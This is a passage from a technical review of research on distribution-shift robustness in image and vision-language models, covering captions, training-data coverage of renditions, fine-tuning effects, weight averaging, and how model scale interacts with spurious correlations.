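Captions are another aspect of data quality. In earlier experiments, models trained on ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text were no more robust than models trained on the photographs with class labels. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) argues that captions can improve robustness if they describe how individual objects vary.

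Suppose most photographs of cows show them on grass. Cows differ in shape and color, while grass looks much the same everywhere, so grass is the easier feature for an ordinary classifier to use. In the mathematical version, each picture has a core feature equal to its class, +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. It also has a spurious feature with very little noise, which matches the class nearly always in training but only half the time in the test. An ordinary linear classifier then gets at most two-thirds of the test pictures right, and at most one-third of those where the spurious feature is misleading.

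CLIP's training compares each image with the captions of other images, including images of the same class. Matching one particular cow to its caption requires the details in which cows differ, so training gives more weight to the feature that varies more. In the simplified model, the score for a class comes out at roughly

2 × core feature + 1 × spurious feature.

When the spurious feature points toward the wrong answer, the core feature contributes 2 on average toward the right answer and the spurious feature subtracts 1. The net signal is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2, so accuracy is Φ(1/2), or 69 percent. When the spurious feature points toward the right answer, accuracy is Φ(3/2), or 93 percent. The average of the two is 81 percent, and no classifier could exceed 85 percent on this task.

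The advantage depends on what is in the captions. If every caption is just "cow", the weight on the core feature falls to 1, so the two features cancel on misleading pictures and accuracy there drops to chance. Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference.

Captions can also help a model learn about one class from pictures of another. If all the pictures labelled "tree" have green leaves, a classifier may treat greenness as part of being a tree. A picture of a wolf in front of a bare tree could correct this, but an ordinary classifier is given only the label "wolf". A caption that mentions the tree lets the model learn that trees don't always have green leaves.

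Xue and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits whose background color almost always predicted the class in training. Captions specifying the variety of digit improved accuracy when the colors became random, but captions specifying the shade of the background had little effect. On two collections of captioned photographs, replacing the captions with bare labels also made models less robust. But in most of the real-image experiments, the researchers trained only a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, so those models did not learn their visual features from the captions.

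The theory is compatible with the earlier negative result, because a Flickr title such as "A Phone Call at Night" gives almost no information about what a payphone looks like. It is harder to reconcile with the experiments of Feuer and colleagues, who found no robustness advantage for caption training on JANuS at any size. Informative captions may well help a model separate features, but the evidence that they affect robustness to natural shifts is much weaker than the evidence that the choice of pictures does.

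A related problem is that web datasets contain far more pictures of some classes than of others, and a model's accuracy tends to follow those frequencies. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that descriptive captions helped reduce this bias. With the number of images held at about 450,000, the extreme imbalance of web data made the bias worse, but its greater variety of pictures within each class reduced it.

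### Removing the closest matches

The remaining possibility is that CLIP did well on the shifted tests because it had trained on very similar images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1 percent of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04 percent had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images, recognizing up to 69 percent of those with duplicates in its training data but only 35 percent of those whose closest training image was quite different.

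To find out how much these matches mattered, the team removed them and retrained the model. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their vectors from a CLIP image encoder. For each test image, they found the closest image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer. After this pruning, the test images were no more similar to LAION than to ImageNet.

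They started with 201 million images, made up of LAION without its internal duplicates plus ImageNet's own training set.

| Images removed from training | Number removed (millions) | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

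The losses in accuracy were small. The CLIP model trained on the pruned data scored 44.8 percent on sketches, while an ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14 percent. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and suggested that CLIP had learned more general features because of the scale and diversity of its training data.

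They also noted a limitation of their test. Deleting the images closest to a sketch of a dog removes other dog sketches but leaves sketches of cats, chairs and bicycles. The model could learn from these how sketches relate to real objects and apply that to dogs.

### Training on photographs alone

Several of the same researchers then tested that possibility in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They set out to remove all drawings and other renditions from the training data, whatever their subject. This addresses domain contamination as well as near-duplicates of particular test images.

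The dataset's 200 million images were too many to sort by hand, so the researchers built domain classifiers, models that classify images by style instead of subject. One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine surface detail counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. The team trained the classifiers on 13,000 of these images and used the rest to choose and test them. When two more people relabelled 3,000 of the images, the majority vote matched the original label 93 percent of the time.

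The team valued purity over keeping every usable image, so they set each classifier's threshold to make 98 percent of the validation images it accepted correctly classified. At that setting, the classifiers recovered only 41 percent of the natural images and 35 percent of the renditions, which means the counts of renditions are lower bounds.

By this count, at least 7.9 percent of LAION's images were renditions, compared with 0.4 percent of ImageNet's. Renditions still made up at least 6.4 percent of the pruned training set from 2023, or more than 11 million images. Pruning had removed the close matches to the test images, but the earlier model was still trained on a very large number of other drawings, paintings and graphics.

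The team then trained CLIP models of the same size on four sets of 57 million images. They also cleaned the test sets by removing photographs from the rendition tests and renditions from the photographic tests. The table gives average accuracy on five cleaned photographic tests and seven cleaned rendition tests.

| Training images (57 million in each set) | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
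| Natural photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained only on photographs scored around 0.4 times as high on most rendition tests as models trained on random LAION samples. They were just as accurate on photographs, so their overall ability to recognize objects hadn't suffered. The gap on renditions was the same in training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs did not close it.

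The team didn't balance the objects shown in the photographs and renditions, which limits the comparison because the two kinds of training image may have covered different classes. Both the photograph-only set and the mixed sets lack the ambiguous images that make up a large part of LAION, such as collages and photographs with big drawn elements. The mixed sets still did as well as the random sample, so renditions were enough to restore the lost accuracy.

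Photographs still helped models learn about renditions. When the team gradually added renditions to training sets of different sizes, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests. A plausible reason is that these models had already learned the shapes and parts of objects from photographs, so they only had to learn how those look in a drawing. However, adding a few renditions improved this accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

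The finding applies to renditions and doesn't explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the models trained only on natural photographs had about as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. LAION's photographs therefore provide that robustness, perhaps because they show objects in more varied settings and poses than ImageNet does. If so, these test images could also be partly familiar to the models. This explanation is much harder to test because nobody has a classifier for "odd viewpoint" or "hard for ResNet-50".

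### Sketches of some things but not others

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, examined more closely what a model can learn from related images. They used DomainNet, a collection of images that shows the same classes in several styles, and chose which styles and classes to include in CLIP's training. All the training sets were similar in size and consisted mainly of photographs. The test always used sketches of the same group of classes, and the model had to identify each sketch's class from among all of DomainNet's classes.

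| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the tested sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| Four other styles | 30.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

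The first row is a useful check on the 2024 result, because a different team using different data also found low accuracy after training on photographs. Diversity did help with an unseen style, since adding clip art, paintings, infographics and rough line drawings raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points without any training on the sketch collection. But the best result without the tested combinations was still 7 points below that of the model trained on them.

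Oddly, sketches of other DomainNet classes made the model slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If all the sketches in training come from one group of classes, the model can learn that sketches always belong to that group, and it will then predict one of those classes when given a sketch of something else. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that weren't possible answers in the test, accuracy rose by about 8 or 9 points. Including a condition for only some classes can therefore create a new spurious correlation between the condition and the label.

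The clearest failure was on Quickdraw, the rough line drawings. After training on all the other styles and on Quickdraw pictures of some classes, the model recognized 50.7 percent of Quickdraw pictures from the classes it had seen in that style, but only 1.7 percent from the other classes. Removing the style names from the captions didn't help. The network processed Quickdraw images through more separate features and pathways than it did the other styles, even when the final vectors looked well aligned. Knowledge of a class learned from photographs and paintings apparently didn't reach the part of the network that handled these drawings.

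The benefit of diversity is not limited to CLIP. Kempf and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers also became more robust as styles were added to the training data, though CLIP models remained more robust. They also reinterpret the 2023 pruning result, suggesting that the model did well on sketches of dogs because it could combine sketches of other things with photographs of dogs.

### More combinations or more images?

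In real datasets, it is difficult to separate the number of images from the number of combinations they cover. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated them in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* by using simple images that vary in two labelled properties, such as color and shape. If each property has n possible values, there are n² combinations. A model trains on k combinations for each value and is tested on all the others. For example, with four colors, four shapes and k = 2, it trains on 8 of the 16 combinations.

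Accuracy on new combinations improved when the training data included more property values or more combinations, but not when it only included more images of the same combinations. With little diversity, the networks learned spurious features. With a moderate amount, they learned to distinguish the values, but their representations of them were tangled. The representation of a combination became close to a sum, with one part for each property, only when diversity was high.

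That additive form explains how a network can handle a combination it has never seen. If the vector for each image is a color part plus a shape part, then

red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square,

and the network can place a red circle correctly after seeing only the other three. Uselis and colleagues proved that, with a perfectly additive representation, two combinations per value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the rest. Pretrained CLIP models did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect. Web data may be part of the reason, since most pairs of a noun and an adjective never occur together in LAION's captions, and even a huge collection may have no melted apples.

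The same distinction appears in image generators. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained them from scratch on simple shapes. Training on many combinations with few images of each worked better than the reverse.

They also tested values outside the training range, which no recombination of familiar parts can supply. A generator trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels drew intermediate sizes correctly 96.8 percent of the time, but managed only 51.5 percent on smaller and larger circles. It failed completely a few pixels beyond the range. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference. Neither did a larger network, at least not consistently:

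| Skill tested outside the training range | Standard network (%) | Larger network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a circle | 51.5 | 44.5 |
| Position of a circle | 29.7 | 42.5 |
| Rotation of an arrow | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Number of circles | 52.5 | 72.1 |

Results varied so much between training runs that the gains in position and number could be due to chance. The models are small and the pictures very simple, but they allow an unusually direct test of size because the experimenters knew exactly what the training data contained.

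### How much is coverage?

More than half of CLIP's accuracy on drawings and other renditions comes from having renditions in its training data. A model trained only on photographs reached 17.8 percent on the cleaned tests, and replacing some of the photographs with renditions added 23 points. Still, 17.8 percent is far above chance when choosing among hundreds of classes, so a model can learn something about drawings from photographs alone.

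In experiments by Kempf and colleagues, training on sketches of the tested classes raised accuracy by 24.8 points over training on photographs alone. Four other styles provided 43 percent of that gain without any sketches from the test collection, and adding sketches of unrelated objects raised the share to 70 percent. Much of the apparent benefit of seeing the test condition can therefore come from nearby conditions. These shares apply to sketches, which closely resemble some of the other styles. For Quickdraw, the corresponding benefit was almost zero.

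How closely pretraining has aligned an image with the name of its class may be a better measure of what a model has covered than the image's similarity to particular training images. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports that this alignment predicts success better than similarity does. Accuracy was close to perfect on well-aligned images and could be almost zero on poorly aligned ones. Methods of further training designed to help models generalize to new styles did poorly on the poorly aligned images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) likewise accepts that the training data of web-trained models probably included most of the styles in existing tests, and calls for harder tests on data that are really new to the models.

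A similar dispute concerns language models, whose training text may contain reworded test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) acknowledges the practical objection that developers can aim to bring every common task into the training distribution, which would make generalization beyond it matter less. For image classifiers, this plan is reasonable when the conditions are known and pictures of them are easy to collect. However, the sketch experiments show that including a condition for only some classes can teach the model a false association. The plan also doesn't help with conditions unlike anything in the training data. In the few tests of such conditions, neither more images nor a larger network reliably made up for the missing coverage.

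## Can broad pretraining correct a bias in later training data?

Developers usually pretrain a model on a broad dataset and then fine-tune it on a narrower one. The narrower data may contain a spurious feature, such as chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs. If the model had learned from its broad pretraining what lungs look like, it might ignore the tubes. This would work only if the robustness it gained from pretraining survived fine-tuning and protected against this kind of error.

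### Effective robustness fades during fine-tuning

Most studies test a model only after fine-tuning ends. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) tested their models after every pass through the data. They used networks pretrained on labelled images, either from ImageNet or from larger collections such as Google's private JFT, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

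The pretrained networks rose well above the line of ordinary models partway through fine-tuning, then fell back toward it. Networks that started from random parameters never rose significantly above the line. The robustness that remained after fine-tuning depended on the shift. A large network pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet had no effective robustness left on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

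The network's ID and OOD accuracies both kept rising during the fading, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicts.

The peak rose as Andreassen and colleagues pretrained on larger random fractions of JFT, though it levelled off for the largest fractions. It also rose when they switched to larger and more diverse datasets. Larger networks had higher peaks too, so network size did add effective robustness here, at least temporarily. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave more effective robustness than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, but lower accuracy.

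Preserving a network's accuracy on its pretraining task is evidently not enough to stop its effective robustness from fading during fine-tuning. To test whether forgetting explained the fading, the team fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without ImageNet pictures mixed in. ImageNet accuracy fell from 69 to 39 percent without the pictures and only to 63 percent with them, but the network kept no more effective robustness.

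Robustness gained from pretraining does not always fade during fine-tuning. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks on photographs from wildlife cameras and tested them on photographs from cameras in new places. The advantage of pretraining on ImageNet showed no downward trend over 12 passes through the data.

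Of the properties of the pretraining images that were tested, their number affected robustness most. Pretraining on 5,000 images was about as good as no pretraining, while 25,000 gave a clear gain in robustness. With the total fixed, robustness was the same whether the images covered more classes or included more examples of each. Pretraining on ImageNet's objects gave as much robustness as pretraining on its animals, even though the final task was to recognize animals.

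This is compatible with the finding that more examples from the same distribution only move a model along its line, because that line is for the wildlife task and the ImageNet pictures come from outside it. Even a random sample of them adds something that the wildlife photographs lack. The result is evidence against the idea that pretraining data must be as varied as possible, at least for this shift.

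### Averaging the weights from before and after

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to keep much of the robustness that fine-tuning removes. If θ₀ is the list of a model's parameters before fine-tuning and θ₁ is the list afterwards, the new model has the parameters

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0.5, which averages each parameter's old and new values, worked nearly as well as the best setting in most of their experiments. The result is a single network of the original size, so it costs no more to run.

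The table gives their results for the largest CLIP model on ImageNet and its usual five shifted versions.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average over five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Only the last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning all layers gained almost 10 points on ImageNet but lost about 5 under distribution shift. The averaged model did better on both measures than either of the two models it was averaged from.

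The benefit of averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' parameters is easiest to explain when only the last layer changes, because this is the same as averaging their outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model was more confident on the shifted sets, so when the two disagreed, the average tended to follow the model better suited to the image. There is no equally simple explanation when all layers change. Averaging two networks trained separately from random starting points gives a useless network, but here the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stayed high across weighted averages of the two.

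Small choices in fine-tuning also had large effects on robustness. Two models fine-tuned with different learning rates (the size of each training step) differed by 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by up to 8 points under distribution shift. A developer who checks only ImageNet accuracy could not tell which model is more robust.

The losses can be much larger when the fine-tuning dataset is small. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on one shifted version of ImageNet and tested them on the others, repeating this for eight versions. The table covers CLIP models with the same architecture, and its last column is calculated from the average change they report.

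| Image-text pairs in pretraining | Average accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | Average accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 38.6 | 31.3 |
| 400 million | 42.6 | 18.8 |
| 2 billion | 48.7 | 15.7 |

The model with the most pretraining data performed best before fine-tuning and worst after it. This doesn't show that broad pretraining is harmful in general, because the supervised models in the study didn't collapse in this way and the size of the loss depended heavily on the training procedure. For a larger CLIP model, switching to a different optimizer with a much lower learning rate cut the loss from 38.1 points to 4.8, and training only the last layer cut it to 2.0. Weight averaging still left a loss of 21.6 points, so it can't always undo severe damage from fine-tuning.

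### In-support and out-of-support shifts

These experiments measure how much robustness remains after fine-tuning, but they don't explain why it disappears on some shifts and survives on others. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proposes that this depends on whether the shift introduces kinds of input that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

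Suppose a model is fine-tuned to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which 90 percent of the cats are indoors and 90 percent of the dogs are outdoors. The model will probably learn to use the setting as a cue, so it will often be wrong if most of the test cats are outdoors and most of the test dogs are indoors. Yet every kind of test picture also occurs in the training data, which includes some outdoor cats and some indoor dogs. This is an in-support shift, which changes only how often familiar kinds of input occur.

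Now suppose that all the training photographs were taken by day and the test photographs at night. This is an out-of-support shift, because the test photographs are a new kind of input. The fine-tuning data contain no night photographs, so whatever the model learned about darkness in pretraining could help. The fine-tuning data do provide evidence about cats outdoors, however, and it favors using the setting.

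Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a kind of linear classifier. Let w_init be the weights after pretraining, and let ŵ be the weights after fine-tuning has converged. Then

ŵ = w*_ref + proj(w_init),

where w*_ref depends only on the fine-tuning data, and proj(w_init) is the part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to every fine-tuning input.

The proof uses the fact that each training step changes the weights by a sum of multiples of the fine-tuning inputs, so the part of the initial weights perpendicular to all of those inputs never changes. Within the directions that the inputs span, the loss has a single lowest point, and training reaches it from any initial weights. The fine-tuning data therefore determine the classifier's behavior on every input in that span, and pretraining can affect its behavior only on inputs outside it.

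In an invented example, the features are the animal's shape, the setting and the darkness of the picture. All the fine-tuning pictures were taken in daytime, so darkness is always 0. Suppose the loss is lowest with a weight of 1 on shape and 1.5 on setting.

| Starting point | Initial weights (shape, setting, darkness) | Weights after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | (0.1, −0.2, 0.9) | (1, 1.5, 0.9) |
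| Pretrained | (3, 0, 0) | (1, 1.5, 0) |

The pretrained classifier ignored the setting at first, but after the later training it relies on the setting exactly as much as the classifier that started with random weights. It still ignores darkness, which will help it at night. Darkness will arbitrarily affect the other classifier's answers.

### Testing the rule on images

Deep networks may not behave like logistic regression, so the team tested the idea on image classifiers. They fitted a baseline to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with 55 pretrained models that were then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches. On ImageNet-V2, none had more than 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Zero-shot CLIP models have about 6 points on the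 same test, so fine-tuning seems to remove most of that advantage.

ImageNet-V2 differs from ImageNet in ways that nobody fully understands. For a cleaner test, the team made four shifts of their own:

| Shift | What changes between training and test | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | In training, half the images have a tint specific to their class; in the test, every tint is random | In-support | Near zero |
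| Class frequency | Common classes become rare and rare classes common | In-support | Near zero |
| Unseen tint | Only the test images have a tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Only the test images are upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The two tint shifts make the most useful comparison because both test sets contain the same randomly tinted pictures. Pretraining helped only when the fine-tuning data had no tints. When those data linked tints to classes, pretrained models relied on the link about as much as models trained from scratch. The experiment doesn't show how the result varies with size, because it used two pretrained models of the same size and the baseline was a single network at different stages of training.

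The team also used a classifier trained to tell ImageNet pictures from test-set images to divide three natural test sets into images that could pass for ImageNet pictures (in-support) and images that could not (out-of-support). On sketches and on the renditions of ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images. The difference remained after the team adjusted for how hard the images were. However, only 162 of more than 50,000 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions were in-support.

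ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well. The classifier put 8,080 of the dataset's 10,000 images in the out-of-support group, and pretraining hardly helped on those either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these images are mostly harder examples of familiar kinds and do not require real extrapolation. This is plausible because the two groups are hard to tell apart by eye. If so, the method can label an image out-of-support when nothing important about it is new.

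The rule would also explain the mixed results of Andreassen and colleagues, since ImageNet-R and ObjectNet look much less like ImageNet than ImageNet-V2 does.

### Sixty-four balanced examples

If pretraining handles unfamiliar inputs but not biases, developers can concentrate on removing biases from the fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize blond hair. In CelebA, 24 percent of the women are blond but only 2 percent of the men, so a model can use gender as a cue, and it will then tend to miss blond men.

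The team built a much smaller dataset of 64 pictures, none of which showed men. They took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair color, leaving everything outside the hair unchanged. Age, hairstyle and other features then occurred equally often with each hair color.

A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had little effective robustness, measured here as worst-group accuracy above what overall accuracy predicts. Fine-tuning the same model on the 64 balanced pictures gave high accuracy and much more effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but they were far less accurate, even with many more pictures. For a given accuracy on women, they were also less accurate on men than the pretrained model. The balanced pictures removed the cue, and pretraining apparently let the model apply what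 it had learned about women's hair to men.

The small size of the dataset may have contributed to this result. Each training step used all 64 pictures, so 16 passes through them took only 16 steps. The model began as a zero-shot classifier for blond hair and probably changed little in that time, whereas training on all of CelebA gave the model many more steps to learn the bias. Comparing the 64 edited pictures with 64 ordinary ones would test the effect of balance more fairly.

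A developer who can't build a balanced dataset can combine pretraining with a separate correction for bias. One experiment combined them on satellite images, where a model has to handle images from later years and do well in every region. Pretraining helped, and so did retraining the last layer with equal weight on each region. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and using both gave the highest effective robustness.

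### Where the rule may fail

The theorem applies to training that has converged. If training stops early, the weights lie between the pretrained weights and those the biased data favor, so some protection against the bias can remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found substantial effective robustness on the spurious tint when they fine-tuned CLIP with a very low learning rate or for very few passes. They set these models aside because the models were generally less accurate on both the original and the shifted images. They also expect that averaging a fine-tuned model with its zero-shot version can help against a bias, since the zero-shot model never trained on the biased data.

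In a second exception, pretrained models had somewhat higher effective robustness than usual when the correlation was very strong, with 90 percent of the training images having their class's tint. Counterexamples were so rare that the test images were almost a new kind of input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues connect this to a 2020 study of language models by Lifu Tu and others, which found that pretrained models learn more from a few counterexamples to a spurious correlation.

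The theorem applies even when the fine-tuning data has no counterexamples. Suppose shape and setting always agree, so that every input is a multiple of (1, 1), and a few wrong labels keep the loss from falling forever. If the initial weights are (3, 1), fine-tuning changes both by the same amount, so the weight on shape stays 2 higher than the weight on setting, and the classifier will go by shape when the two disagree. If the initial weights are (1, 3), it will go by setting. Pretraining therefore decides the outcome when the correlation is perfect, as it is for an agent trained without any distinguishing levels. Pretraining could also favor the wrong feature. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hadi Salman and others in which a network pretrained on ImageNet remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class.

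The other half of the rule, that fine-tuning doesn't change behavior on unfamiliar inputs, may also fail for deep networks. The same parameters process familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so training on familiar inputs can change how the model handles unfamiliar ones. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that when the fine-tuning data link the task to some incidental property, the model reproduces that property even on inputs unlike any in the data. Pretraining may therefore protect less against biased fine-tuning data than the theorem implies.

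Recent results suggest that lighter methods of adaptation, which change fewer parameters, can still pick up a bias. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The classifier was trained to classify cars in UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object are spurious features. It had 81.2 percent accuracy overall but 38.7 percent on the worst group. Zero-shot CLIP did worse, with 50.0 percent overall and 0 percent on its worst group, so averaging the two would probably not have helped.

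The unchanged encoder already contained the shortcut, since changing only the background between two pictures lowered the similarity of their vectors about as much as changing the kind of car. A classifier trained on biased data could therefore use either the background or the car. Mertia and colleagues also tested methods that remove a named cue from the vectors. The two methods given the correct cues did worse on the worst group than the plain classifier. Their own method, which pushes apart similar pictures of different classes, did much better without the cues.

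*FiLoRA* (2026) compared full fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains a small set of added parameters), and changing only the prompt. With all three methods, predictions changed substantially when the experimenters removed spurious features from the input. Light adaptation can preserve accuracy on unfamiliar images, as Hwang and colleagues found, but still let a model use a cue that helps it fit its training data.

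The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning of pretrained models on example answers with two methods that learn from preferences between answers. The training data contained a spurious feature in either 10 or 90 percent of examples. The models often, but not always, did worse at the higher rate. The preference methods were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, but no method was best on every task.

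Corrective data can affect more than the bias they target. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious correlations that had misled image-and-language models, each with one original picture and ten synthetic ones. Before fine-tuning, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered 35.2 percent of the questions about held-out correlations. Fine-tuning on original pictures of other correlations raised this to 45.6 percent, and fine-tuning on synthetic pictures of those other correlations raised it to 78.4 percent. The synthetic set was also larger, which may explain part of its advantage. The model became less accurate on pictures without a misleading cue, which suggests that part of what it learned was to rely less on cues that are usually helpful.

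## Do larger models rely less on spurious features?

To learn whether size changes a model's reliance on a spurious feature, researchers need to separately score images on which the feature and the label disagree. They can do this with worst-group accuracy. Blond men are rare in the CelebA photographs, so a classifier that gets all of them wrong loses very little average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

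### Large networks can memorize the exceptions

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size directly. For CelebA, they trained a residual network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious feature, they fitted simple classifiers to between 1 and 10,000 random features. They upweighted the rare groups to discourage shortcuts, so blond men as a group counted as much in training as blond women.

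| Model | Worst-group error in training (%) | Worst-group error in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA, networks wide enough to fit every training image | 0 | Over 60 |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds, enough features to fit every training image | 0 | 42.4 at best |

Average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who checked only the average would have picked the models that were worst for blond men.

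Without the upweighting, worst-group error was high at every network size. The upweighting had worked for small networks, so increasing the size cancelled its effect rather than creating the reliance on gender or background.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by what a network has to memorize. A large enough network can get every training image right in many ways. It can use the spurious feature for the majority and memorize the exceptions, recognizing each by incidental details that don't recur in new images. Or it can use the core feature and memorize the images where that feature is unclear. They hypothesize that training favors the solution with less to memorize.

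Suppose, for example, that 950 of 1,000 training images follow the spurious feature and 50 contradict it, while the core feature points to the wrong answer in 16 percent of all images. The network must memorize 50 images if it uses the spurious feature and 160 if it uses the core feature, so training favors the spurious feature. Discarding 900 of the images that follow the spurious feature leaves 100 images. The network must still memorize 50 of them if it uses the spurious feature, but only 16 if it uses the core feature, so training now favors the core feature.

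A small network lacks the capacity to memorize 50 images. If those images carry extra weight in the training loss, the network gets a lower loss by relying on the core feature than on the spurious one.

Upweighting fails in large networks for a reason that is easiest to see in logistic regression. Once a classifier can fit every example, further training brings it toward the max-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap. That classifier is the same however much weight each example carries. It is also the classifier with the smallest weights among all those that fit every example by a fixed margin, and memorizing an example requires additional weight. For n training examples, of which m contradict the spurious feature, the squared length of the weights is

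at most a + b · m / s for some classifier that uses the spurious feature, and

at least c · n / s for every classifier that ignores it,

where a, b and c are constants and s measures the size of the incidental details in each example. When m is a small enough share of n, a classifier that uses the spurious feature has smaller weights.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that worst-group error can be at least two-thirds for a large enough model and below one-quarter for a small one. The theorem requires an extreme case, in which at most one example in about 2,000 contradicts the spurious feature, but their simulations show the same pattern when one in ten does. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 percent, and the largest models had about 55 percent. The larger models did better than all the small ones when the groups were equal in size. Larger models also did better when the spurious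 feature was noisy enough compared with the core feature.

On real images too, whether size helped or hurt depended on the composition of the training data. When the team discarded majority images until all groups were equally large, larger networks had lower average and worst-group error. A large network trained on the 3.4 percent of CelebA that remained had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the small network trained on the full dataset.

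Most developers don't upweight rare groups, so ordinary training matters more in practice. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses ordinary training and proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and in-distribution test loss. Some reliance can lower the loss, so a model that does better on in-distribution data doesn't necessarily rely less on the spurious feature.

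### A survey of 194 image-text models

Sagawa and colleagues trained their classifiers on the biased datasets. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) instead tested 194 public image-text models zero-shot. The models ranged from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and covered 16 families and 24 training datasets, the largest with 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

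They compared ordinary accuracy on ImageNet with worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where gender is the one spurious attribute, and on UrbanCars, which has two. Each UrbanCars image shows a car and another object pasted onto a background, and the model must classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a pickup. In the hardest images, both the background and the object are associated with the wrong type, as when a pickup appears on a city street with a traffic light.

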